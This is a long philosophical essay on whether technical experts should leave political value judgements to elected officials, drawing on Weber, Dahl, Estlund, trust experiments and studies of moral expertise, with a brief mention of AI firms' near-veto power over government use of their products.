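# Should technical experts defer to elected officials on political value judgements? The general question and the case of AI firms

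## What does it mean for an expert to defer on values?

Governments rely on experts to tell them what a policy or a technology will probably do. Somebody must then decide whether the result is worth having. One common view is that elected officials should make that decision, and that experts should leave it to them even when they disagree with the officials' choice. Philosophers and social scientists have argued about this view for more than a century, in debates about technocracy, value-free science and the division of labour between experts and citizens.

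During the lockdowns of 2020, an epidemiologist could estimate how many infections a month of closed schools and shops would avert. But epidemiologists have no special training in judging whether those infections mattered more than a month of schooling and the ordinary freedom to leave the house. In her April 2020 essay *What Do Experts Know?*, the philosopher Iskra Fileva found two gaps between what epidemiologists know and the advice to lock down. The first is factual, because epidemiologists are not experts on the economic effects of closures or on the serious depression that isolation causes in some people who live alone. A committee that included psychiatrists and economists could close that gap. The second would remain, because even a complete list of harms and benefits does not establish how much each one matters.

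### Technical judgements and value judgements

Fileva defines an expert as someone who holds many true beliefs about a subject, understands it deeply, and can form justified beliefs about it without relying entirely on another expert's word. A careful reader of books on cosmology may meet the first two conditions without being a cosmologist. *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy* (Christensen, Holst and Molander, 2022) adds a social condition, which is that someone outside the field must want the knowledge and ask for it. On both accounts, expertise is limited to a domain, so a virologist is a layperson on pensions.

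A technical judgement is a claim, based on specialised knowledge, about what is the case or what would happen, for example that closing schools for four weeks will cut transmission by a certain amount. A value judgement is a claim about what is better, fair, permissible or worth what must be given up for it, for example that the cut in transmission is worth four weeks of schooling. No number of technical judgements entails a value judgement. Christensen and colleagues insist on this as a point of logic, but concede that the two are mixed in practice, and that expert groups asked only to describe or forecast often end up ranking values. Philosophers also dispute whether even careful technical advice can be free of values, since anyone who accepts an uncertain claim risks harm if it turns out false (they call this inductive risk). The distinction is still of some use. Fileva cites a study by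 Victor Fuchs in which economists broadly agreed on factual questions and split almost evenly on value-laden ones, roughly as one would expect if their shared training informed their views on the facts but not on the values.

Some value judgements are the expert's to make. A physicist ought to prefer the better-supported theory to the more beautiful one, and Fileva treats that ranking as intrinsic to physics. Nobody thinks the physicist should defer to elected officials on it.

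Other value judgements belong to a single person. Fileva imagines Ana, whose oncologist recommends chemotherapy. The treatment would reduce the chance of her cancer returning by 10 percent, but it would also cause hair loss, anaemia and nausea, and keep her away from work for several months at a bad moment in her career. A retired man of seventy-five might gladly accept the same trade-off. The oncologist knows the odds, but whether they are good enough depends on how Ana ranks the outcomes. Fileva thinks this would hold even if every oncologist in the world recommended the treatment.

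A lockdown imposes the same rule on millions of people who rank health, schooling and liberty differently, so there is no single affected person whose values an expert can defer to. A value judgement that binds people who disagree about it is a political value judgement, and a society needs some way to decide whose ranking prevails.

### Ends for citizens, means for experts

The standard answer is that citizens and their representatives choose the ends and experts find the means. Its classic source is *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture the German sociologist Max Weber gave to students in Munich in 1917. Weber argued that when you take a stand on a practical question, a scientist can tell you what means it requires and what side effects you will have to accept. If the means repel you, the scientist can make you face the choice between giving up the end and accepting the means. The scientist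 can also point out which deeper commitments your stand fits and which it contradicts, but has no authority beyond that. For example, Weber said that doctors know how to keep a terminally ill patient alive, but that whether the life is still worth living is not a question for medical science.

Weber started from the strong premise that ultimate values conflict and no scientific procedure can rank them. But he thought each individual must choose among them, and his argument gives no reason to leave that choice to a parliament. His immediate concern was also narrower than policy advice. He objected to professors preaching politics in the lecture room, where students could not answer back, but was content for them to campaign in the press or at public meetings.

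In *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose the "basic aims" of society. These include everything people value for its own sake, including limits on what the state may do, and the trade-offs among those values. Citizens elect representatives, who bring rival packages of aims to the legislature and bargain over them. Legislators, administrators and experts then work out how to achieve the aims and which trade-offs the facts impose. For example, economists estimate how much a higher minimum wage would raise unemployment, if at all, and voters decide how much unemployment to accept for the sake of better wages.

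Elected officials in this scheme speak for citizens on ends and also help to devise the means. Their value judgements carry weight because they stand in for the voters' judgements, so an official who quietly substitutes private aims breaks the arrangement. Christiano calls this a principal–agent problem, the risk that people who act on behalf of others will serve themselves. He claims only that the division of labour can work, and leaves it to social scientists to establish whether it does. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), he later called the model incomplete, because citizens who set the aims also need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing them, and that confidence depends on factual knowledge that some citizens have and many lack.

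A further difficulty is that when elections leave trade-offs vague, elected officials make the value judgement themselves rather than passing on the voters' judgement. In the lockdown case, no party had campaigned before 2020 on a considered view of how many weeks of school a given number of lives was worth, so ministers had to decide this quickly while in office.

### Three things that "defer" can mean

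Suppose the epidemiologist gives the health minister her estimates, and the minister reopens the schools. If the epidemiologist thinks this is a mistake, what would it mean for her to defer?

She might come to believe, as the minister does, that the schooling is worth the extra infections, but it is hard to see why an official's decision should change her belief. McMyler's *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (2014) distinguishes authority over belief from authority over action, and a minister's office confers the latter. Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, writes that political bodies can issue pre-emptive reasons for action, which replace a person's own weighing of the matter rather than adding to it. The reopening order gives a headteacher such a reason to open the school, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that the schooling is worth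 the extra infections.

Alternatively, she might let the minister decide. She gives him honest estimates and argues for closure if she wants to, but she then accepts the decision to reopen and bases her next forecast on open schools. She does not exaggerate her estimates to scare him into reversing it. Experts can fail to defer in this way without openly defying the minister. Weber recalled in *Politics as a Vocation* that a man could become Prussian minister of education without having attended a university, while the specialists under him had passed examinations and knew the technical problems far better. Weber thought the head of a division was therefore more powerful than the minister in routine business.

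Or she might carry out the decision by drafting the reopening guidance, training the inspectors and defending the policy at the press briefing. Weber expected this of civil servants. He thought an official who believes an order is wrong should object but, if his superior insists, should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. Otherwise, Weber warned, the whole apparatus would fall to pieces. Even this form of deference doesn't require the civil servant to change his mind about the order.

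The epidemiologist can let the minister decide without agreeing with the decision or helping to carry it out. Suppose she still thinks reopening the schools is a mistake and tells a journalist so. She declines to write the guidance, and resigns if her post requires her to write it. A colleague writes it instead, and the schools open. This is a refusal, because she has declined to take part but left others free to go ahead. If she had locked away the only copy of the infection data until the minister relented, she would have been exercising a veto, the power to stop others from going ahead, and the minister would no longer have been the one deciding. The distinction is clear here because a colleague was available. If nobody else could write the guidance, her refusal would have much the same effect as a veto, whatever she intended.

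Deference, then, means leaving a decision to someone else and acting on the outcome, whether or not one agrees with it. Acting on the outcome means treating it as the decision in force, as the epidemiologist does in her forecast, but she does not have to do the minister's work.

### The deference thesis

With these terms in place, the common view comes down to one sentence, the deference thesis:

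> When a public decision depends on a political value judgement, technical experts should leave that judgement to elected officials and act on it, whether or not they agree.

The thesis covers only value judgements. If the minister announces that the virus does not spread in schools, he has made a technical claim, and the epidemiologist need not defer to it. Weber thought that a teacher's first task was to make students recognise facts inconvenient for their own party, and advisers have the same task. An expert who trims the estimates to suit the minister has not left the decision to him, because the minister is then weighing costs and benefits that do not exist. Christensen and colleagues recount a similar complaint about the experts who advised Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, to postpone the lockdown in spring 2020. Critics said they had paid too much attention to what politicians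 wanted and to polls showing public dislike of hard measures.

The thesis allows an expert to state her view on the value question as a citizen, before or after the decision, provided that she does not present it as a finding. The "should" is a moral claim about how people with specialised knowledge ought to behave, and its truth does not depend on what their contracts say. As worded, the thesis has no exceptions, so one convincing case in which an expert ought not to leave such a judgement to an elected official would refute it, though a weaker version might survive.

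Under the deference thesis, experts defer to officials about values. Philosophers have written a great deal about a different question, when laypeople should defer to experts about facts. Moore (2020), in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise*, calls the usual form of this question the "expert-novice" problem, in which a person without the relevant knowledge has to use credentials, track records and conflicts of interest to judge who has it. One can accept either kind of deference while rejecting the other. They are connected, though, because a minister who cannot follow experts' estimates cannot weigh them. Moore is fairly hopeful that representatives can learn enough of a specialism's language to question its experts without being able to practise it.

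This difference matters when interpreting how governments responded to expert advice during the pandemic. Christensen and colleagues note that politicians in Norway and Denmark imposed stricter lockdowns than their experts recommended, while governments in Belgium and the Netherlands were at times unwilling to go as far as experts urged. A government that departs from advice because it disbelieves the infection estimates does not trust its experts on the facts, whereas one that accepts the estimates but weighs the harms differently is making a judgement that, under the thesis, belongs to elected officials. The two can look alike from outside, and a politician who dislikes the facts has some incentive to present the disagreement as one about values.

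### Who counts as an elected official?

An elected official, such as a legislator, a mayor, a president or a prime minister with a seat in parliament, wins office by public vote and can lose it the same way. Most experts seldom deal with elected officials. The officials who commission forecasts, chair committees and sign contracts are mostly appointed, as are even the cabinet secretaries who run departments in the United States. Christensen and colleagues describe how far governments have delegated decisions as well as administrative work, with independent central banks setting interest rates in many countries and more than 40 agencies operating in the European Union.

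Appointed officials can still be owed deference on values, by delegation. In what Moore calls representative expertise, voters authorise representatives, who grant limited powers to experts in government and supervise their use. An appointed official has a claim to deference on values to the extent that such a chain links the office to someone voters can remove. A health secretary who carries out an elected president's policy has a good claim. The head of an agency that the law shields from ministers' instructions has a weaker one, and may well be an epidemiologist herself, in which case she is among the experts who should defer under the thesis. Her knowledge does not strengthen her claim, at least if Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, is right that superior expertise does not normally create a duty to obey, though it may be useful in designing institutions. Weber's civil servants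 illustrate the difference between obeying superiors and respecting voters, since the Prussian ministers of the old regime served a king and could not be dismissed by an election.

The question is harder for AI firms, because the people who best understand a new model work for the company that sells it and controls who may use it. If an epidemiologist refuses to help, the government can still open schools, but a company with few rivals can come close to vetoing a policy by declining to supply its product on the government's terms. In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute over such terms.

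## Why should experts leave value judgements to elected officials?

Under the deference thesis, an epidemiologist who has studied school closures for years should give way to a minister who may have thought about them for an afternoon. Defenders of the thesis cannot assume that the minister has better judgement, so they appeal to political equality, voters' power to dismiss officials, the ways experts differ from the public, and the trust experts need for people to believe them about facts. These arguments have different weaknesses and do not all support the same kind of deference.

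### Political equality

The American political scientist Robert Dahl defended democracy against what he called guardianship, rule by a minority chosen for its superior knowledge and virtue. Plato's philosopher-kings are the classic example. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture taken from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) tested the case for guardianship on nuclear weapons policy, which seemed to favour it most because few decisions are as complex and none could harm more people.

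Dahl argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good rather than their own. He accepted that nuclear policy requires specialised knowledge that most people will never have. But it also depends on whether a country may risk a nuclear war in order to deter one, which targets it may aim at, and whether surrender would at some point be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who set American nuclear policy were specially qualified to answer these questions, and he suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

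Even with better forecasts, someone would still have to make value judgements. Dahl imagined a choice between two strategies. Strategy A offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost everyone in the United States. Strategy B is considerably less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of war is 10 percent under A and 50 percent under B. The expected loss is then about 10 percent of the population under A and 12.5 percent under B, so someone who cares only about expected deaths should choose A. Someone who thinks the end of a nation is far more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of it could reasonably choose B. Dahl argued that a choice like this has no expert answer. He added that in psychological experiments, people choosing between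 a safe option and a gamble with lives often switch when the experimenter rewords the options without changing their substance, and that sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

The argument from equality can be set out like this:

1. Citizens disagree about a political value judgement that will bind all of them.
2. Experts are no better qualified than other citizens to make it.
3. In that situation, giving some people's values extra weight wrongs the rest.
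4. An expert who settles the matter gives her own values extra weight, whereas an elected official acts on behalf of citizens who each had one vote.
5. So experts should leave the judgement to elected officials.

Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects the claim about qualifications, replying to Dahl that governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. But David Estlund has argued that even real moral knowledge would not entitle the people who have it to rule.

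The fourth premise looks weaker to me than to its defenders.

Ministers are individuals too, and when they decide how many weeks of school to give up to save a life, their judgement counts for more than any voter's. This is usually justified on the grounds that voters with equal votes lent them that power, which holds only if ministers make the judgement themselves. Dahl cites a White House official who looked after the "football", the briefcase containing the nuclear launch codes, from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's. According to this official, no new president received more than one memorandum about its contents, and no president could open it, because only aides and the head of the White House Military Office knew the combination. If a president does not know what the options are, the people who drew them up have already made much of the value judgement.

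In *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*, Peter accepts that rule by experts would undermine citizens' equal freedom by subjecting some to the will of others. But she points out that ignoring expertise can do great harm, and can itself threaten equal freedom if the resulting decision violates a minority's rights. Equality is therefore a strong reason for experts to defer, but other reasons can outweigh it.

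Equality is a reason to let officials decide. An epidemiologist who declines to draft the reopening guidance gives her values no extra weight in the decision, provided somebody else can draft it. Equality also does not favour elected officials in particular, since a referendum would satisfy it at least as well.

### Accountability

Elected officials have a further advantage, which is that voters can take back the power they lent. Dahl distinguished delegating authority from giving it away for good. People who hand authority to guardians and come to regret it have no remedy short of revolution. The argument runs:

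1. Anyone who makes political value judgements will sometimes choose badly, or choose to suit themselves.
2. The people bound by those judgements therefore need a peaceful way to replace whoever makes them.
3. Voters can replace elected officials but not experts.
4. So experts should leave such judgements to elected officials.

Experts are more accountable than the contrast with elected officials suggests. Ministers can dismiss advisers, and a legislature can rewrite the law that protects an independent agency. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, argue that experts can also be held accountable without elections. Laws and guidelines can require them to use scientific methods where these exist, to show how their conclusions follow from their arguments, and to publish their background material. Other specialists can then criticise their work.

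These checks work best on technical judgements. A rival epidemiologist can find a wrong transmission rate in a published model. If the advice puts preventing infections ahead of schooling, she can point out that this is a value judgement, but her training does not qualify her to say whether it is the right one. Peer criticism can therefore keep experts honest, but it does not make them accountable to the public for their values.

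Elections are limited in a different way, because voters can punish officials only after the event. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives the example of Indian leaders who start a nuclear war that nobody wants. Nobody could then reverse the decision or contest it democratically. Fear of losing office might restrain an official beforehand, but not one who is about to retire. This weakens the case for elected officials without strengthening the case for experts, whom voters could not remove in time either. Even in ordinary times, elections give voters little control over particular decisions, and if representation fails seriously, officials may lose their claim to deference.

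Accountability requires experts to be open about who decided what. If the epidemiologist exaggerates her forecast to keep the schools closed, voters will praise or blame the minister for the epidemiologist's choice. Accountability also gives people inside the administration some reason to carry out decisions properly or resign, because voters judge a policy partly by its results. If school inspectors quietly neglect the reopening rules, voters can learn little from the results about the minister's judgement. This does not oblige an academic outside government to volunteer to help.

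### Unrepresentative values and interests

If experts were a random sample of the population, their value judgements would at least tend to resemble everyone else's. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that they inevitably grow apart from the public. In a passage from 1927 that Brown, in *Against Expertise*, quotes, he warned that experts become "a class with private interests and private knowledge". This suggests a third argument:

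1. Experts differ from the public in income, education, outlook and stake in their field.
2. These differences affect their value judgements.
3. A value judgement that binds the public should reflect the public's values.
4. Elected officials reflect those values better than experts do.
5. So experts should leave such judgements to elected officials.

A 2024 essay on the blog Interfluidity describes how this can happen without anyone intending it. In the financial crisis, governments made financial stability the priority, so they had to listen to bankers, who understood the system. The bankers' remedies rescued banks and their creditors but squeezed people with mortgages. During the pandemic, public health experts assumed that preventing disease should come first. The writer agrees with that priority but notes that it also gave the profession the most status and discretion.

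AI researchers are a useful test because several surveys have compared them with the public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. The experts came from the authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences.

| Pew survey response | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
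| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The gaps are large, but most of these questions mix a forecast with a value judgement. Experts may expect AI to do more good than the public does because they know more about it, stand to gain from it, or care about different things. We can't tell from Pew's figures which of these reasons explain the gaps. The two groups gave similar answers on regulation, where different values might have led them to disagree. 56 percent of the experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would do too little than too much.

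Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by asking about forecasts and values separately. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) asked separately about the likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value of 71 short AI scenarios, and reported that experts and the public shared some views and differed on others. Researchers can also ask a question that technical knowledge does little to answer. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Most of both groups were opposed (64 percent of the practitioners and 90 percent of the public), but 31 percent of the practitioners were in favour, compared with 4 percent of the public. Loakman and Lin note a possible conflict of interest,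 since easier access to data may help practitioners' pay and careers. They recruited respondents through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, so the percentages may not hold for either group as a whole.

Experts also disagree with one another. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, but only 36 percent of female experts did. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. A minister who consults one group rather than the other may therefore take on different values along with the technical advice.

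The evidence supports a limited version of the argument that officials should decide because experts' values differ from the public's. The values sometimes differ, especially where experts have something to gain, but the size of the difference has to be measured separately in each field. Elected officials are not a random sample of the population either, though they have to win votes from people unlike themselves. The argument supports letting officials decide and has no bearing on who should carry out the decision. A government could also reduce the difference in values by appointing a more varied panel of experts.

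### Trust

Before the 2020 US presidential election, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how people responded to this. In an online experiment in July and August 2021, half of 4,260 American participants read a summary of the endorsement and the other half read about the journal's new visual design. Everyone then answered questions about *Nature*, the two politicians and scientists in general. The analysis covered the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Trump.

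Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63, which are large effects for a single short message. Zhang also offered participants articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. In the control group, 37.1 percent of Trump supporters asked for the articles from *Nature*, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Their trust in US scientists generally also fell, but by only 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The gains among Biden supporters were small and mostly not statistically significant, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

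A separate study of the 2020 journal endorsements, described in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, also found a loss of trust in science, most pronounced among conservatives. Findings like these support a fourth argument for deference:

1. Citizens and governments need to believe experts about facts, above all in an emergency.
2. When experts take political sides, people on the other side believe them less.
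3. Experts who contest officials' value judgements are taking a political side.
4. So experts should leave those judgements to officials.

Zhang's experiment is good evidence for the second premise, although it measured reactions only once and involved an unusually famous journal. The third premise is much less secure. Endorsing a presidential candidate is very different from telling a journalist that the schools should have stayed closed, and milder interventions seem to damage trust less. *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* reports a trial in which researchers added a recommendation to wear face masks to social media posts about what masks do. They had expected this to reduce trust in science and scientists, but it had no overall effect on any of their five measures.

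*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments which suggest that scientists lose more credibility when their activism is more disruptive. In the first, with 491 participants, a climate scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed slightly less competent than one who gave public lectures (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations), but participants agreed with both about equally. In the second, with 636 participants, a scientist arrested for blocking trains was rated 0.63 standard deviations lower in expertise than one who only taught and did research, and trust in the scientist's whole field was 0.25 standard deviations lower. The two experiments used different comparison scientists, so the figures do not measure exactly how much more an arrest harms credibility than a rally does.

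Other evidence is mixed. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) tested 2,856 Americans' reactions to climate protests in *Out of the labs and into the streets*. Thürmer and colleagues report that scientists who joined a protest were no less credible than those who only endorsed it, but the study did not include scientists who did neither. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg showed invented academic profiles to 4,000 Americans. Respondents found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and credibility fell further as scientists' political posts became stronger. Yet in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, a survey of 71,922 people, majorities in most countries wanted scientists to engage more in policymaking.

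On this evidence, the trust argument gives experts a reason to avoid partisan campaigning but little reason to keep quiet about a particular policy. Trust also depends on how experts appear to the public. An expert who secretly overrode the minister would lose no trust unless someone found out, and one who deferred on every decision could still lose trust by endorsing the minister's opponent. The argument can even be a reason not to help carry out a decision, because an epidemiologist who defends the reopening at a press conference may look like the minister's ally.

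### Feyerabend and lay supervision

In *Science in a Free Society* (1978), the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend argued that laypeople should supervise science itself, as well as make value judgements. As Brown explains, Feyerabend proposed that citizens elect committees of non-experts to examine scientists' work before society relies on it. The committees would review the evidence for theories before schools taught them, the safety of nuclear power stations, and the effectiveness of scientific medicine compared with its alternatives. He also wanted a formal separation of science and state, like that of church and state. Governments could still consult scientists, but only as they might consult any other interest group.

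Feyerabend held this view partly because he thought scientists often speak with authority on matters they have not studied. His favourite example was a 1975 statement against astrology signed by 186 leading scientists, many of whom knew nothing about it. He also believed that determined laypeople could learn enough to question specialists, as trial lawyers do when they cross-examine expert witnesses. And he held that citizens should take part in fundamental decisions "even if it should lower the success rate of the decisions", because participation makes people free and teaches them to judge for themselves.

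Brown sets out a serious objection, drawn from the sociologist Bruno Latour. Critics usually need their own laboratory to dispute a laboratory result effectively, while a reader can challenge a historian's argument using a library. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that scientists also rely on a trained sense of what is plausible, which they cannot fully put into words. A lay committee could ask good questions about a reactor and still be unable to tell whether the engineers' answers were correct.

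The arguments for deferring to elected officials on values do not extend to technical questions. The equality argument depends on experts being no better qualified than anyone else, but they are better qualified to estimate how often a cooling system will fail. The accountability and unrepresentativeness arguments give citizens reason to check technical claims, particularly when experts profit from them, but not to settle those claims by a lay vote.

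Feyerabend preferred to separate science and state through a slow erosion of scientific authority rather than a single political act. He thought that many people were not yet ready for the separation, and that they would gain the maturity they needed by taking part in citizens' initiatives.

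## Can anyone be an expert on values?

The simplest argument for leaving value judgements to elected officials is that technical training teaches people nothing about values. But somebody else, perhaps a moral philosopher, might have the insight that an epidemiologist lacks, and then it is hard to see why the minister's opinion should prevail over the philosopher's. People who defend deference in this way therefore tend to rely on a stronger claim, that there are no experts on values at all. Showing that such experts are hard to recognise would not establish this, because, as Holst and Molander point out, experts can differ from other people even when it is difficult to tell them apart.

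### What a moral expert would know

The answer depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone believes. If they are right, people can be correct or mistaken about whether, for example, it is wrong to close schools for a month to avert a given number of infections, and it would be surprising if everyone were correct about such questions equally often.

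Noncognitivists think that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than beliefs that could be true or false. On this view nobody has discovered more moral truths than anybody else, so "moral expert" has to mean something else, perhaps someone who knows the relevant facts, reasons well from them and holds consistent attitudes. Others think that a trade-off is worth making if the people affected would prefer it. In that case an expert might be someone who is good at finding out what people prefer, such as a pollster.

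In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) argues that noncognitivism matters less here than it seems to. A noncognitivist can still hold that sex discrimination is unjust, and Estlund needs only a minimal sense of truth, in which that statement is true if sex discrimination is unjust. Anyone who accepts this can also accept that some people are more likely than others to have the right convictions. Most of us already think that some of our fellow citizens have terrible moral judgement, which implies that others have better judgement.

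To rule out all expertise on political values, someone would have to claim that political decisions can be better or worse only in how people made them. Estlund calls this claim political nihilism. It implies that campaigners for racially fair laws are deeply confused, because there is no standard of justice that existing laws fail to meet. The stronger claim that no moral answer is better than another would also undercut the deference thesis, which is itself a moral claim.

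### Are moral philosophers moral experts?

When the Australian philosopher Peter Singer arrived at Oxford in 1969, many philosophers thought their job was to analyse moral language, not to tell people what to do. Singer disagreed in a short 1972 article, *Moral Experts*, which he later recalled in a Tanner Lecture (Singer 2024). Someone who wants to think a moral question through, instead of following the code they grew up with, has to gather the relevant facts, combine them with their moral views and watch for bias in their own favour. Singer argued that moral philosophers are better placed to do this than most people, because they are trained to spot bad inferences, understand moral concepts and can think about moral questions full-time. They still have to learn the facts, so a moral expert on school closures would need to read a good deal of epidemiology. The argument works even if there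 are no moral facts, because the same skills help people make their attitudes consistent.

Archard (2011) argues in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* that modern moral philosophers anchor their theories in common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers would reject a theory that implied torturing people for fun was permissible, for example, so their evidence is something everyone has. Archard offers this as a better argument against moral expertise than the usual ones, such as that morality is not objective or that nobody can identify the experts.

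Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects this argument. Its weak point is that people who share a starting point may not be equally good at reasoning from it. Native speakers, for example, are the final authority on which sentences sound right in their language, but a linguist knows things about its grammar that most of them do not. Archard similarly concedes that only philosophers can fully develop a set of moral judgements, but thinks that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want other people to defer to them.

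Common-sense morality also gives little guidance on many of the trade-offs that governments face. Hardly anyone has a settled conviction about how many infections a month of schooling is worth, and rival moral theories give different answers. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) describes a more modest role for philosophers, which is to help other people make better-informed choices. This leaves room for disagreement about how much weight each cost and benefit should have, which is what the minister has to decide. So a philosopher could be very useful to him without being an expert on that judgement.

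Philosophers are more confident that moral expertise exists. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, and the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers have a stake in the answer, and those surveyed disagreed about what the expertise consists of.

### Taking moral views on trust

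Even if there are moral experts, someone who simply believes them may not understand why they are right. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which for Hills includes being able to explain why something is wrong and to work out what follows in a new case, such as wearing leather. If Eleanor gives up meat, she does the right thing without grasping why it is right, and Hills thinks her action therefore loses moral worth.

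Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), starts from how odd beliefs like Eleanor's seem. It seems normal to believe that a train leaves at noon only because a station clerk said so, but much stranger for someone who already has the relevant facts to believe a moral claim on the same basis. McGrath thinks this is a puzzle for moral realists, because if there are moral facts, relying on someone who knows them better should be just as ordinary. McGrath later added that moral judgement is hard to check independently. People can compare a forecaster's record with the weather, but to find out whether an adviser is usually right about morality, they have to use the same moral judgement they hoped to improve.

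Still, there is a case for trusting an ethicist's verdict. A minister whose family business would gain from reopening has reason to doubt his own judgement. If he insists on working the question out himself in order to understand it, his mistakes will harm other people. But a minister who simply accepted the verdict could not explain to parliament why the schools were closed, or work out what to do when a new variant changed the numbers.

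These worries do not count against the deference thesis, which asks experts to act on officials' value judgements but not to believe them.

### Testing the philosophers

If moral expertise involves consistent judgement, researchers can test for it. An expert's judgement of whether an act is right should not depend on which of two stories they read first, or on which of two equivalent descriptions they see. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the stories influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

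All participants read two versions of the trolley problem in random order. In one, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or by pulling a lever that drops a person in front of it. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Among those who compared diverting with pushing, 24 percent rated both acts the same if they read about diverting first, and 45 percent did if they read about pushing first. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent gave equal ratings when diverting came first, and 56 percent did when pushing or dropping came first.

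The second test used the kind of gamble with lives that Dahl had mentioned. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. Some participants read that programme A would save 200 of them, while programme B had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average. Other participants read the same options in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under A. The test also included a similar story about a nuclear meltdown.

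| Chose the gamble in the first story they read | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Options described as lives saved | 32% | 43% |
| Options described as deaths | 79% | 83% |

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and the instructions asked them to consider other ways of describing the case. They took longer, but order and wording influenced them just as much. Philosophers who already knew about these effects, or who claimed expertise on the problems, were no less influenced. In 2012, the order of the stories had also influenced whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. In 2015, it made no significant difference to their endorsement.

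Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople and found more mixed results. Describing outcomes as lives saved or as deaths again influenced both groups. But in a story about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five saved or the fisherman killed, while the effect on philosophers was not statistically significant. Wiegmann later conceded that the shark result would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

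All these experiments asked for fairly quick answers to artificial stories, while Singer's claim was about people who gather facts and spend a long time on a question. A philosopher who spends a year on school closures may well notice that two descriptions of a policy are equivalent. Still, the results give a minister little reason to trust a philosopher's quick judgement over anyone else's. They don't suggest government staff would do better either, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more prone to framing effects than college students.

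### Being right and being in charge

Even if philosophers had passed these tests, Estlund would deny that they had earned the right to decide. He calls the step from knowing best to being entitled to rule the "expert/boss fallacy", and answers it with a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund's argument that superior wisdom cannot supply it runs as follows:

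1. Some political decisions are better than others, and some people know better than others which these are.
2. Nobody has authority over other people, or may coerce them, unless there is a justification for it that every qualified point of view could accept.
3. Whoever is put forward as wiser than the rest, some qualified point of view will deny it.
4. So their wisdom cannot justify their rule, even if it is real.

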